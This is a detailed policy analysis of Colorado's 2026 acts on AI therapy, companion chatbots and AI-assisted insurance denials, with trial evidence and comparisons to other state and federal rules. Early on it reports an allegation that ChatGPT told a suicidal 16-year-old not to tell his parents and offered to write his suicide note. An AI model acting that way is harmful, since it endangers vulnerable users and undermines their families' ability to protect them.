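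The sponsors' press release also cites Stanford researchers who concluded in 2025 that language models "should not replace therapists." They found that the models expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some common and critical conditions. The release doesn't name the models or give their failure rates, and companies have since replaced those models several times. The finding justifies testing current models before anyone relies on them in a crisis, but it can't show how well they would respond.

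The sponsors also relied heavily on deaths to make their case. The Center Square describes testimony to Congress about a 16-year-old boy who told ChatGPT that he was thinking of suicide. The chatbot allegedly told him not to tell his parents and offered to write his suicide note. No therapist had prescribed ChatGPT to him, and nothing in the account suggests that he believed it was a licensed professional. The therapy act hardly addresses such a case, though the chatbot act's crisis protocol does.

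### What the trials have found

Researchers have tested AI therapy in several trials since early 2025, and the results depend largely on what they compared it with. The best known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College trained on simulated therapy conversations. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating used Therabot for four weeks, while 104 others waited for access. Depression scores fell by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale among the users and by 2.63 among those waiting.

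A difference of 3.5 points is substantial, but a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on one know they are getting nothing, and almost any attention might help them more. The trial supports the claim that Therabot is better than no treatment, which is the real alternative for many people, but it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a company-led study with no comparison group, followed 299 American adults who used a model from Slingshot AI. Average depression and anxiety symptoms fell considerably within ten weeks, but people often seek help at their worst and then improve anyway. Despite this average improvement, 57.2 percent of the participants fell into a group that did not respond.

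Two trials compared therapy chatbots with general ones. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to an AI therapy app, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. The therapy app's users did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between the groups were not significant. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, tested a chatbot that teaches emotional skills with 45 university students. The language of students who used it became more positive than that of students who used a general chatbot, but the researchers say the findings do not establish clinical efficacy.

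If specialized apps are no better than ChatGPT, Colorado's distinction between products sold as therapy and products that merely discuss it has little medical basis. These trials are too small to show whether the apps are better, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected among 185 people divided into three groups.

The trial closest to what Colorado allows is a Swedish one, reported in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). It enrolled 263 adults in a nine-week online program. Some received weekly written feedback from a human, while others received feedback drafted by a language model and reviewed by a licensed psychologist. The researchers also misled some participants about which kind they were getting, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of beliefs about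 its source.

Symptoms fell by similar amounts with AI and human feedback, and what participants believed made no detectable difference. But the researchers stopped before reaching their planned 480 participants. They had decided in advance to call AI feedback no worse than human feedback if they could rule out a disadvantage of 3.32 points on a 68-point scale, and their results were too uncertain to do so. Ten of the 13 human therapists were students in their last semester of clinical training, so experienced therapists might have done better.

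The psychologist who reviewed the AI feedback in this trial did not change any of the messages. The drafts may have been good enough to send, or the psychologist may have missed problems, since a reviewer who sees hundreds of acceptable drafts may stop looking for bad ones. The trial's results don't show which explanation is correct. Colorado relies on the same kind of review for treatment plans.

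Limbic, a British company that makes AI for mental health care, ran a trial in which 227 people with depression or anxiety symptoms each completed one text-based therapy session. Its system earned higher ratings than licensed therapists, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), a weak source. Text-based sessions suit a language model better than they suit a therapist, and ratings of a single session don't measure recovery.

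*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combines 11 trials with 2,220 participants and finds a small-to-moderate average benefit of 0.46 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from a large benefit of 1.02 to a slight harm of 0.10. Results varied so much between trials that the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

These studies also bear on Rydin's claim about relationships. Therabot's users reported a bond comparable to the one outpatients report with human therapists. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), a trial with distressed university students, found that those who felt a stronger alliance with the AI also improved more. So people can form something like a therapeutic relationship with software. It is less clear whether they should, given the evidence that attachment to a chatbot can grow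 without any increase in its benefits.

The trials provide the least evidence about suicide risk, the danger that most worried legislators. The Swedish trial responsibly excluded people with a significant risk of suicide or severe depression, so it doesn't show how the system would handle them. It found no more negative effects with AI feedback than with human feedback. In the Slingshot study, clinicians confirmed that the automated safeguards had escalated cases appropriately. Neither result shows how often a chatbot would miss a suicidal user among the millions of people who already ask general assistants for advice.

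### Too few therapists

The case against the act starts with the shortage of mental health care. About 47 percent of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers, according to DHInsights. McBain and colleagues note that 18 percent of American adolescents had a major depressive episode in a single year, and 40 percent of them got no treatment. Chatbots are cheap and available at any hour, and a teenager can use one without asking a parent for a ride or an insurance card. The health insurance act stops insurers from paying for AI psychotherapy, so Coloradans who want it must pay for it themselves or use something free.

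Because of the real-time rule, AI can't relieve much of this shortage by saving therapists time. A therapist who takes part in a client's hour-long chatbot session still spends an hour on it. Hlynsson and colleagues estimate that written feedback takes about 20 minutes per patient each week, so a therapist with 30 patients in such a program spends ten hours a week writing. If she could review AI drafts in four minutes each, she would need two hours and could take on many more patients. Whether Colorado allows this depends on whether a draft she approves counts as communication by her or by the AI, which is unsettled.

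The act clearly bars Colorado therapists from giving clients Therabot to use between sessions, except in a supervised study, because its makers designed it to treat depression. Even if a larger trial confirmed its benefit and the FDA cleared it, the legislature would have to amend the act before therapists could use it this way.

Organized opposition was mild. The Colorado Technology Association told reporters in March that some provisions of the therapy and health insurance bills might be "overly broad or difficult to implement," without saying which, and asked for amendments. The Senate then removed the provision that would have cost technology companies the most, a ban on offering AI psychotherapy to the public, but left the real-time rule for therapists in place. As a result, people waiting months for an appointment can talk to a general chatbot, but therapists are not allowed to assign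 their patients one that researchers have tested as a treatment.

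## When may a health insurer use AI to refuse payment?

From January 1, 2027, a Colorado health insurer may let software recommend refusing a treatment as medically unnecessary, but a qualified person must review and approve the refusal before the insurer issues it. The insurer may let software approve treatment without human review. This difference is central to the health insurance act, one of seven state laws listed in Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

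### Where software enters the review

Insurers review some requests before treatment, which they call prior authorization, some during a hospital stay, and some after the patient has gone home. Companies organize the work differently, but a request usually goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The doctor's office sends the diagnosis, the proposed treatment and medical records | Extract the relevant facts from the records |
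| Coverage check | The insurer checks that the plan covers the service and whether it needs review | Apply the plan's rules |
| First clinical review | A nurse compares the request with written criteria and approves it or passes it on | Score the request, or approve it at once |
| Doctor's review | A doctor working for the insurer decides the remaining requests, sometimes after calling the patient's doctor | Recommend a decision, or predict how many days of care the patient will need |
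| Notice | The insurer sends its decision and reasons | Draft the letter |
| Appeal | Another reviewer at the company looks at the case, and after that an independent one outside it | Summarize the file |

Simple software has handled the early steps for years, for example by approving a scan whenever the request includes a diagnosis code on a set list. Newer systems make predictions from the records of earlier patients. These predictions can be right on average but wrong for a particular patient, such as a man who lives alone up three flights of stairs.

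### What the act requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), as signed, applies to health insurers and the contractors that review care for them, including pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage. It also applies to organizations that manage publicly funded mental health care.

An AI system must base its determination on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances as the requesting provider presents them, and other relevant information in the record. It may not rely "solely on group data, without reference to the individual's data." Almost any system can meet the group data rule, because a system that predicts from a database of other patients refers to the individual's data if it uses her age and diagnosis. The requirement to use her clinical history and the provider's account is harder to meet, although the words "as applicable" give insurers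 some room to argue about when it applies.

The remaining duties are less exact. Insurers must periodically review the system's performance "to maximize accuracy and reliability", but the act sets no interval or acceptable error rate. They must keep audit logs and use health data only for its stated purpose. The ban on discrimination adds little because it covers only uses that already violate other laws.

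Insurers must also tell the responsible state agency what they use AI for, at which points in the review they use it, who oversees it, and how they keep audit records. The act does not require them to give patients this information, or even to tell patients who are denied coverage that software scored their requests.

The main safeguard is that a licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional must review and approve any denial of coverage based wholly or partly on medical necessity. The reviewer must be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved." Someone must also check the plan's terms of coverage. An insurer can still use software alone to refuse a claim when the plan excludes the service or a form is missing.

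The act does not define "denial." If a doctor requests 20 days of care and the insurer approves ten, it has in effect denied the other ten, and a court would probably apply the rule to them. It is less clear whether the rule binds the organizations that manage public mental health care, because the act mentions only "a carrier's denial." These organizations must tell the state "whether a human must approve an adverse determination", which suggests that human approval is not always required. Federal Medicaid rules separately require a person with appropriate expertise to make such decisions in managed care.

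Part of this was already law. Since October 15, 2025, a state insurance regulation has required a provider acting for the insurer to be "ultimately responsible" when certain algorithms inform a decision to modify or deny care (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). That regulation applies only to algorithms that use outside consumer data, and only before or during treatment. The new act covers AI systems whatever data they use, and requires someone to approve each denial, not just be responsible for it.

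### No payment for AI psychotherapy

Health insurers, Medicaid and the state children's plan may not cover psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly with a patient. They can still pay for a human therapist who uses video calls, electronic records or billing software. The act makes no exception for a product that performs well in trials or that the FDA has cleared as a treatment.

The ban changes little at first. State agencies told legislative analysts that Medicaid and the state employees' health plan already did not pay for care delivered by AI, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1139* (2026). The ban will matter more if AI therapy proves effective, because insurers could not cover it without a new law.

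### Two references that point to the wrong place

The health insurance bill, as introduced, contained its own definition of an AI system. In March, a House committee replaced it with a reference to the definition in Colorado's 2024 AI law. The legislature passed the ADMT Act, which rewrote that part of the law, a day after it passed the health insurance bill. In the Colorado General Assembly's text of the ADMT Act, the paragraph that the health insurance bill refers to now defines "automated decision-making technology" instead of an AI system. Both acts take effect on the same day, so the reference will be out of date from the start.

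If courts apply the new definition, it could help some patients because it is not limited to AI and would cover a simple scoring formula as well as machine learning. But it excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarize or organize information for human review. A system that summarizes a 300-page medical record for the insurer's doctor could therefore fall outside the act, even if the summary left out the most important fact.

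The definition fits the psychotherapy ban badly, because a therapy chatbot may talk with a patient without ever helping anyone make a decision about her. Read literally, the ban might not cover the products it was meant for. The Medicaid ban also cites the wrong paragraph for its definition of AI, one that now defines a type of mental health organization. A court would probably overlook both mistakes and follow the legislature's obvious purpose, and legislators could correct them in a few lines.

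### What the House removed

As introduced in the Colorado General Assembly, *House Bill 26-1139* also covered therapists and chatbots. It would have regulated "mental health companion chatbots," meaning systems that hold personal, emotionally responsive conversations about mental health and that a reasonable person would believe could provide therapy or help with a mental health condition.

| Subject | Introduced bill | Signed act |
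|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI systems and any "algorithm" that informs human decisions | AI systems |
| Human check | "Independent" review and approval of a denial or delay | Review and approval of a denial |
| Discrimination | No use that results in it, even indirectly | No use that violates other laws |
| Disclosure to state agencies | How the insurer will use and oversee AI | Four specific items |
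| Mental health companion chatbots | Notices every 30 minutes, a crisis protocol and no sale of users' mental health data | No rules |
| AI that delivers psychotherapy without a professional | Unauthorized practice of psychotherapy | No rule |
| Therapists | Must name the AI systems they use, and may not bill insurers for AI therapy | No rules |
| Payment for AI psychotherapy | Banned | Banned |

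The House Health and Human Services Committee made most of the cuts on March 4, when it amended the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139*. The hearing took less than half an hour, according to the General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1139* (2026). The three listed witnesses supported the bill, and two represented mental health organizations. All three testified before the sponsors offered the amendments that removed most of the bill's mental health provisions.

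The most likely reason for the cuts is overlap with two other bills. The same committee approved the therapy bill that day, and the chatbot bill already had a crisis protocol. But neither act has a close equivalent to two of the provisions that were cut. One banned all sales of identifiable mental health data from these chatbots, though Colorado's general privacy law does require consent to use sensitive health data. The other required an annual count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide.

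For patients seeking coverage, the removal of "delay" from the human review rule matters most. An insurer's software may hold a request for another week, or ask for more records, without anyone approving the delay. For someone waiting to start chemotherapy, a long enough delay can do as much harm as a denial. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026), the Colorado Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) and the legislature's final fiscal note all miss this change and describe the rule as covering delays. The last two also mention a ban on billing for AI therapy that the House had removed.

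### A stroke patient's request

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman who bought her own health plan has a stroke. Her hospital asks the insurer to pay for 20 days in a rehabilitation facility, but the insurer's software gives the request a low score and recommends therapy at home.

| Stage | Lawful denial | Unlawful denial |
|---|---|---|
| What the software uses | Her history, her doctor's account of her condition and her hospital record | Only her age and diagnosis, compared with other patients |
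| Who looks at the recommendation | A physician who understands stroke rehabilitation | Nobody, or a clerk with no clinical license |
| What that person does | Reads her record, checks the plan's terms and approves the denial | Releases a batch of letters |
| What she receives | A denial that she can appeal | A denial that she can appeal |

Either of the first two failures alone would violate the act. The letters in the two cases could be identical, so the patient would have trouble knowing which one she had received. A denial can also be lawful but medically wrong. If the physician reads the whole record but misjudges how well the patient can manage at home, the insurer has still complied with the act.

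The hardest case lies between the two columns. Suppose the right kind of physician spends ten seconds on the software's summary, then approves the denial. The insurer would argue that the act requires only a licensed person's review and approval, and that this denial had both. The patient's lawyer would answer that nobody can evaluate "specific clinical issues" in ten seconds, let alone the plan's terms. The lawyer has the better argument, but the act does not set a minimum time or require the physician to open the original record.

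### Who would act on a violation

The act has no penalty clause and does not give patients a right to sue. It is part of the insurance code, so the insurance commissioner would have to use general powers over the industry to enforce it against carriers. Legislative staff expect the Division of Insurance to write new rules on AI in claims processing and to review the insurers' disclosures, without extra money.

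The stroke patient may have a better remedy in an older Colorado law, which lets policyholders sue an insurer that unreasonably delays or denies a benefit and recover twice the benefit's value. A denial that no qualified person approved would be good evidence that the insurer acted unreasonably. Because the older law covers delay, it partly makes up for what the House removed. It is much less useful to people insured through work, because federal judges in Colorado have generally held that federal benefits law overrides it.

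### The lawsuits and the denial rates

Senator Cutter, one of the sponsors, said in May 2026 that Coloradans were being "denied coverage for life-saving healthcare by AI without human oversight" (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee*, 2026). The press release does not identify a patient or an insurer. If a state-regulated insurer was doing this at the time with an algorithm that used outside consumer data, it was probably already breaking the October 2025 regulation.

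The best known case concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used a flawed AI program, nH Predict, to deny the patients care. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The class could include thousands of people in 21 states (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool as a guide and not to make coverage decisions.

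In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. The company has since had to hand over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, wrote that update in late September. Neither the ruling nor the handover of information establishes that the allegations are true.

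The posts repeated the claim that the program has a 90 percent error rate. That figure comes from the families' allegation that patients win about nine in ten appeals. The families also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, if an insurer issued 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Those appeals don't show whether the other 99,800 denials include tens of thousands of mistakes or hardly any, because people who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than people who do not.

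Broader figures have the same weakness to a lesser degree. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that Medicare Advantage insurers received about 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023 and fully or partly denied 6.4 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials. Insurers reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed denials, or about 9.6 percent of all denials. Some reversals happen because the doctor sends missing records, so a reversal does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake.

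People with marketplace plans appeal even less. KFF found that insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19 percent of in-network claims in 2023, and patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of those denials. Insurers upheld 56 percent of the denials they reconsidered. These figures exclude Colorado, which runs its own marketplace. Only about 6 percent of the denials were for lack of medical necessity. If Colorado insurers deny claims for similar reasons, the human review rule would apply to a small share of denials, although these often decide whether a patient gets treated.

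Colorado will soon have better data of its own, because insurers must publish how many prior authorization requests they approve and deny, as the Colorado Division of Insurance explains in *Concerning Deadline Extension for Prior Authorization Reporting*. The first figures, for 2025, were due by May 1, 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Extends Prior Authorization Reporting Deadline to May 1, 2026*, and provide a baseline from before the act. A fall in denials after 2027 would be encouraging but would not prove that the act was the cause, since insurers are also changing their software and their lists of treatments that need approval.

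In a December 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, 61 percent were worried that AI is making denials more common. Doctors see the denials but usually not the software behind them, so the survey is better evidence of their distrust than of AI's effect on denials. Consumer representatives have also warned that unregulated AI could lead to incorrect denials and discrimination, according to the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *New Report Urges Guardrails and Oversight of AI Use*.

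Insurers respond that software makes review faster and more consistent. The Gazette reported that Representative Lieder, a sponsor of the act, agreed that it can, but asked who is responsible when an automated system makes the decision. The case for speed is strong because most requests are approved, and patients gain nothing by waiting for a person to confirm an approval. In June 2025, the insurers' trade association AHIP announced that its members would answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time in 2027, and that medical professionals would continue to review every refusal made on clinical grounds. If insurers keep both promises, Colorado's rule should require little change from them.

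Consistency is a more doubtful benefit of using AI. Two nurses may decide similar cases differently, which is unfair to one of the patients. But an AI system that gives too little weight to whether a patient has help at home will repeat that mistake in every case.

### Does the human reviewer change anything?

The evidence so far suggests that requiring a signature does not change much by itself. In 2023, ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system to flag claims whose diagnosis did not match the treatment, and that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster.

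A licensed physician had approved all of those denials. Whether Colorado's act would forbid the practice depends on how much a reviewer must do for it to count as "review", and on whether the outdated reference to the 2024 AI law means the act covers simple sorting software.

Employers can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length that nH Predict had projected. A nurse who said a patient needed five more days would have missed that target. A U.S. Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its review. Automation may have contributed to the rise, but other changes at the company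 could also explain it.

Appeals, however, provide some evidence that human judgment can change the result. When another person reviews a Medicare Advantage denial afresh, the insurer usually reverses it. But an appeal differs from the review that Colorado requires, because the patient's doctor has objected, there may be new records, and the reviewer knows that somebody disputes the decision. A doctor working through a queue of software recommendations has none of these reasons to look harder. In the Swedish therapy trial, the psychologist who checked the AI's messages did not change any of them.

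The ADMT Act defines the reviewer's task much better. For "meaningful human review", a person must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and "not default to the system output." The health insurance act has no such definition, and the House deleted the word "independent," which might have imposed some of the same requirements. The Division of Insurance could try to set a similar standard in its rules, though insurers might object that the legislature considered stronger wording and dropped it.

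The division could also check whether reviewers are judging cases independently. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 10,000 denials and its doctors approve 9,950. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they are, because the software may be excellent. But if patients then appeal 500 of these decisions and win 400, the doctors have probably been approving too many denials. The audit logs that the act requires should contain most of the data the division needs, and the division could ask how long reviewers spent on each case. The act does not require insurers to report any of these figures.

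### Who is outside the act

The largest group outside the act is people in self-funded employer plans, where the employer pays for workers' care itself and usually hires an insurance company only to run the plan. About two-thirds of American workers with job-based coverage are in such plans, according to KFF's surveys. Workers may not know they are in one, because their cards carry the insurer's name either way, but their employer's benefits office can tell them.

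The reason is the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. States can therefore regulate an insurance policy that an employer buys, but they may not treat a self-funded plan as an insurer. Colorado's act applies to any "carrier" that uses AI in utilization review, so the state could argue that it binds an insurance company even when the company is administering a self-funded plan. That argument would probably fail, because the act would then control how the plan decides its members' claims.

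Federal rules give these workers some protection. If a member appeals a denial that rests on medical judgment, the plan must consult a health care professional who took no part in the first decision. The rules do not mention AI, and this protection applies only to people who appeal. Colorado's act may also help some workers indirectly, if an insurer finds it easier to use one review process for all its customers.

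| Patient's coverage | Do the rules on AI in utilization review apply? | Does the ban on paying for AI psychotherapy apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan bought individually, or an insurance policy bought by an employer | Yes | Yes |
| Self-funded plan of a private employer | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Medicare Advantage | No | No |
| Medicaid, for mental health care | Yes, but perhaps not the rule on human approval | Yes |
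| Medicaid, for other care | Generally not | Not relevant |

The act does not cover Medicare Advantage plans because federal law overrides state standards for them, except those on licensing and solvency. Colorado therefore could not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth suit, whose experience is the most common argument for such laws. Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a suitable health professional review any denial based on medical necessity. Those rules are similar to Colorado's, so the suit suggests that such requirements may not prevent disputes over what the reviewers actually did.

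### Why the ADMT Act does not fill the gap

A patient refused coverage usually has no rights under the ADMT Act, even though the act lists insurance and health care among its subjects, because of its exemptions for insurers and for organizations covered by the federal health privacy law. The health privacy exemption also covers an insurer's contractors, such as a company that runs the review software.

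A hospital that uses automated technology to decide whether a patient qualifies for discounted care must explain the decision and the technology's part in it. But if the patient's insurer uses similar technology to refuse payment for the same hospital stay, neither the ADMT Act nor the health insurance act requires the insurer to disclose that to the patient. The ADMT Act does allow the insurance commissioner to write new rules on what insurers must disclose to consumers. The commissioner could require insurers to state in a denial letter when software recommended the denial, and to give the qualifications of the person who approved it.

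## How do the acts compare with other states' laws, and could federal law block them?

On the day Governor Polis signed the chatbot act, Healthier Colorado announced that the state now had the strongest law in the country on child safety and conversational AI. Later in the same press release, the group called it "one of the strongest laws of its kind." That description is defensible, but whether the act is the strongest depends on which protection matters most to the reader. Colorado was not the first state to pass such a law.

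By September 2026 twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. New York's law has applied since November 2025, more than a year before Colorado's takes effect.

The table sets Colorado's act beside four of the others, as their legislatures first passed them.

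| | Colorado | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those that mainly simulate human conversation | Those designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those able to sustain a human-like relationship | Those able to sustain a human-like relationship |
| Age estimation | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
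| Notice that it is AI | At the start and every three hours, or a permanent label | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Where users could be misled; every three hours for minors | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | Notice that it is AI, plus break reminders for minors |
| Response to talk of suicide | Crisis referral, with escalation for repeated or severe signs | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, under a protocol the operator must publish | Crisis referral, also for eating disorders | Crisis referral, with further help based on clinical best practice |
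| Can an injured user sue under the law? | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of a violation | Probably up to $20,000 each | Up to $15,000 a day | $1,000 each or actual losses, paid to the user | Up to $7,500 each, besides private damages | $1,000 each or actual losses, paid to the user |

One advantage of Colorado's act is that it covers chatbots that mainly converse, even if they never act like a friend. A company therefore cannot avoid the act by arguing that its general assistant forms no relationships. Tobey and colleagues find similarly broad wording in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Colorado's twelve exclusions narrow its act's coverage somewhat.

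The other advantage is age estimation. Most of these laws protect a minor only if the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Only Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires it only in proportion to the risk that users can reach sexually explicit features.

The main weakness of Colorado's chatbot act is that injured users probably cannot sue under it. Under California's chatbot law, by contrast, a family can sue for their losses if a chatbot ignores their son's messages about suicide and he injures himself.

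Colorado can seek much larger sums from a company, though. If an operator's crisis protocol failed for 30 days and 500 users got no referral, New York could seek at most $450,000. Colorado could seek $10 million by counting one violation per user. In California, the minimum damages would total $500,000, but only if all 500 users had suffered an injury and sued.

Connecticut goes further than Colorado in restricting which chatbots companies may offer children. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, and Tobey and colleagues say its list of those interactions is broader than other states'. Cynthia Montoya asked Colorado's legislators for something close to this. A company in Connecticut can't defend itself by proving that it tried every feasible filter if it could foresee that the filters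 would fail. But almost any product built on a general language model can have a harmful conversation with a determined teenager, so a strict reading would stop companies from offering most of these products to minors.

Tobey and colleagues also report that only Oregon and Hawaii refer to clinical practice, even indirectly, in their rules on suicide. That understates the Colorado and California laws, which both require evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal ideation.

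### Earlier limits on AI therapy

Colorado's therapy act began as a near copy of an Illinois law from August 2025. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions. It also forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Colorado's bill had nearly all of these restrictions when it was introduced, but the legislature removed many of them.

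| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A therapist lets AI treat a client | Banned | Banned | No specific ban | Allowed only while the therapist takes part in real time |
| A company offers a therapy chatbot with no therapist | Banned | The company may not present it as able to provide professional care | Allowed, with disclosures and limits on advertising and data | The company may not present it as psychotherapy or a professional's work |
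| Maximum fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 for therapists, $20,000 for companies |

Colorado's rule for therapists is looser than Illinois's and Nevada's because it lets a client practice with an AI character during a session. Its rule for companies resembles Nevada's because both depend heavily on how a company describes its product.

Utah's 2025 law addresses some of the objections to Colorado's approach by allowing mental health chatbots and regulating how companies run them. A company may not sell users' identifiable health information, and it gains a defense against some claims if it files a written policy with the state on matters such as testing and the involvement of licensed professionals. This gives companies a legal reason to make their chatbots safer, whereas Colorado's act gives them a reason to rename theirs. However, Utah lets an untested product reach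 people in distress as long as it carries the required notices.

Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws devoted to mental health chatbots, including newer ones in Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Connecticut separately forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably provide "mental health services," with narrow exceptions.

### Earlier limits on AI denials

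The health insurance act also borrows from California. Senate Bill 1120, in force there since January 2025, requires a reviewer "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved," and Colorado's act uses the same phrase. Both states forbid decisions based solely on group data.

California's version is stronger in two ways. Under it, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Colorado's signed act requires human review only of denials, because the House removed delays from the rule, though Snell & Wilmer's summary mentions them. California's law also applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool," so an insurer cannot avoid it by calling its system simple sorting software.

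Two other states have dealt more directly with doctors who simply approve what software recommends. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgment on such denials and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars the use of an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. An insurer in Texas might argue that a recommendation is not a determination, but that would be harder to argue there than in Colorado, where the act is written on the assumption that software will make recommendations. California's law has no counterpart to Colorado's ban on paying for AI psychotherapy.

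### What the president has ordered

A federal statute, or a valid regulation under one, overrides a state law if the two conflict or if Congress has reserved the subject for the federal government. The president cannot displace a state law by order. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this point against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and he is right on the basic principle.

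President Trump put pressure on the states with Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025. He told the US attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in a federal broadband program after networks are built.

The order's exception for child safety applies only to the bill that the president's advisers are to recommend to Congress, which should not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. The provisions on lawsuits and broadband money contain no such exception. The task force could therefore challenge the chatbot act without disobeying the order, although suing to block protections for children would be politically awkward.

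The administration has already come close to that in Minnesota, which banned "nudification" software that produces realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. When Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the ban, the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Its proposal would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws that protect children. That exemption would clearly cover a ban on child sexual abuse material that applies however the material is made. It may not cover Colorado's child safety act, because the act was written specifically for chatbots.

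The Federal Trade Commission followed on July 1 with a proposed policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The statement's theory that states may not push AI systems toward less accurate answers fits the chatbot act badly, because the act requires a chatbot to be truthful with users about being a machine. A policy statement also gives only the agency's view, which courts need not accept.

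### What Congress might do

Congress could override all three acts, but it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then, proposals to block state AI laws have become narrower, and some would leave Colorado's acts almost untouched.

The proposal that most threatens the chatbot act came from the White House in June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the administration offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas of people and age verification if Congress would block state AI laws. This trade is easier to pass than a moratorium on state AI laws alone because legislators could defend it to parents by pointing to the federal protections. The wording of the federal law would determine whether Colorado's rules on emotional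 dependence and crisis referrals survived.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the leading U.S. House bill in June. The draft would have stopped states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Colorado's acts mostly regulate what companies and professionals do with finished systems. The main exception is the rule on emotional dependence. In the Colorado House text, it covered how an operator structures and optimizes its chatbot's responses, so a company could have argued that it regulated development.

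Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits, and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that it expressly keeps state protections for minors, laws that apply generally, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. Applied to Colorado, those exceptions should save:

- the chatbot act's duties to minors;
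- the therapy act's rules for therapists, who use AI;
- the health insurance act, which binds insurers that deploy it.

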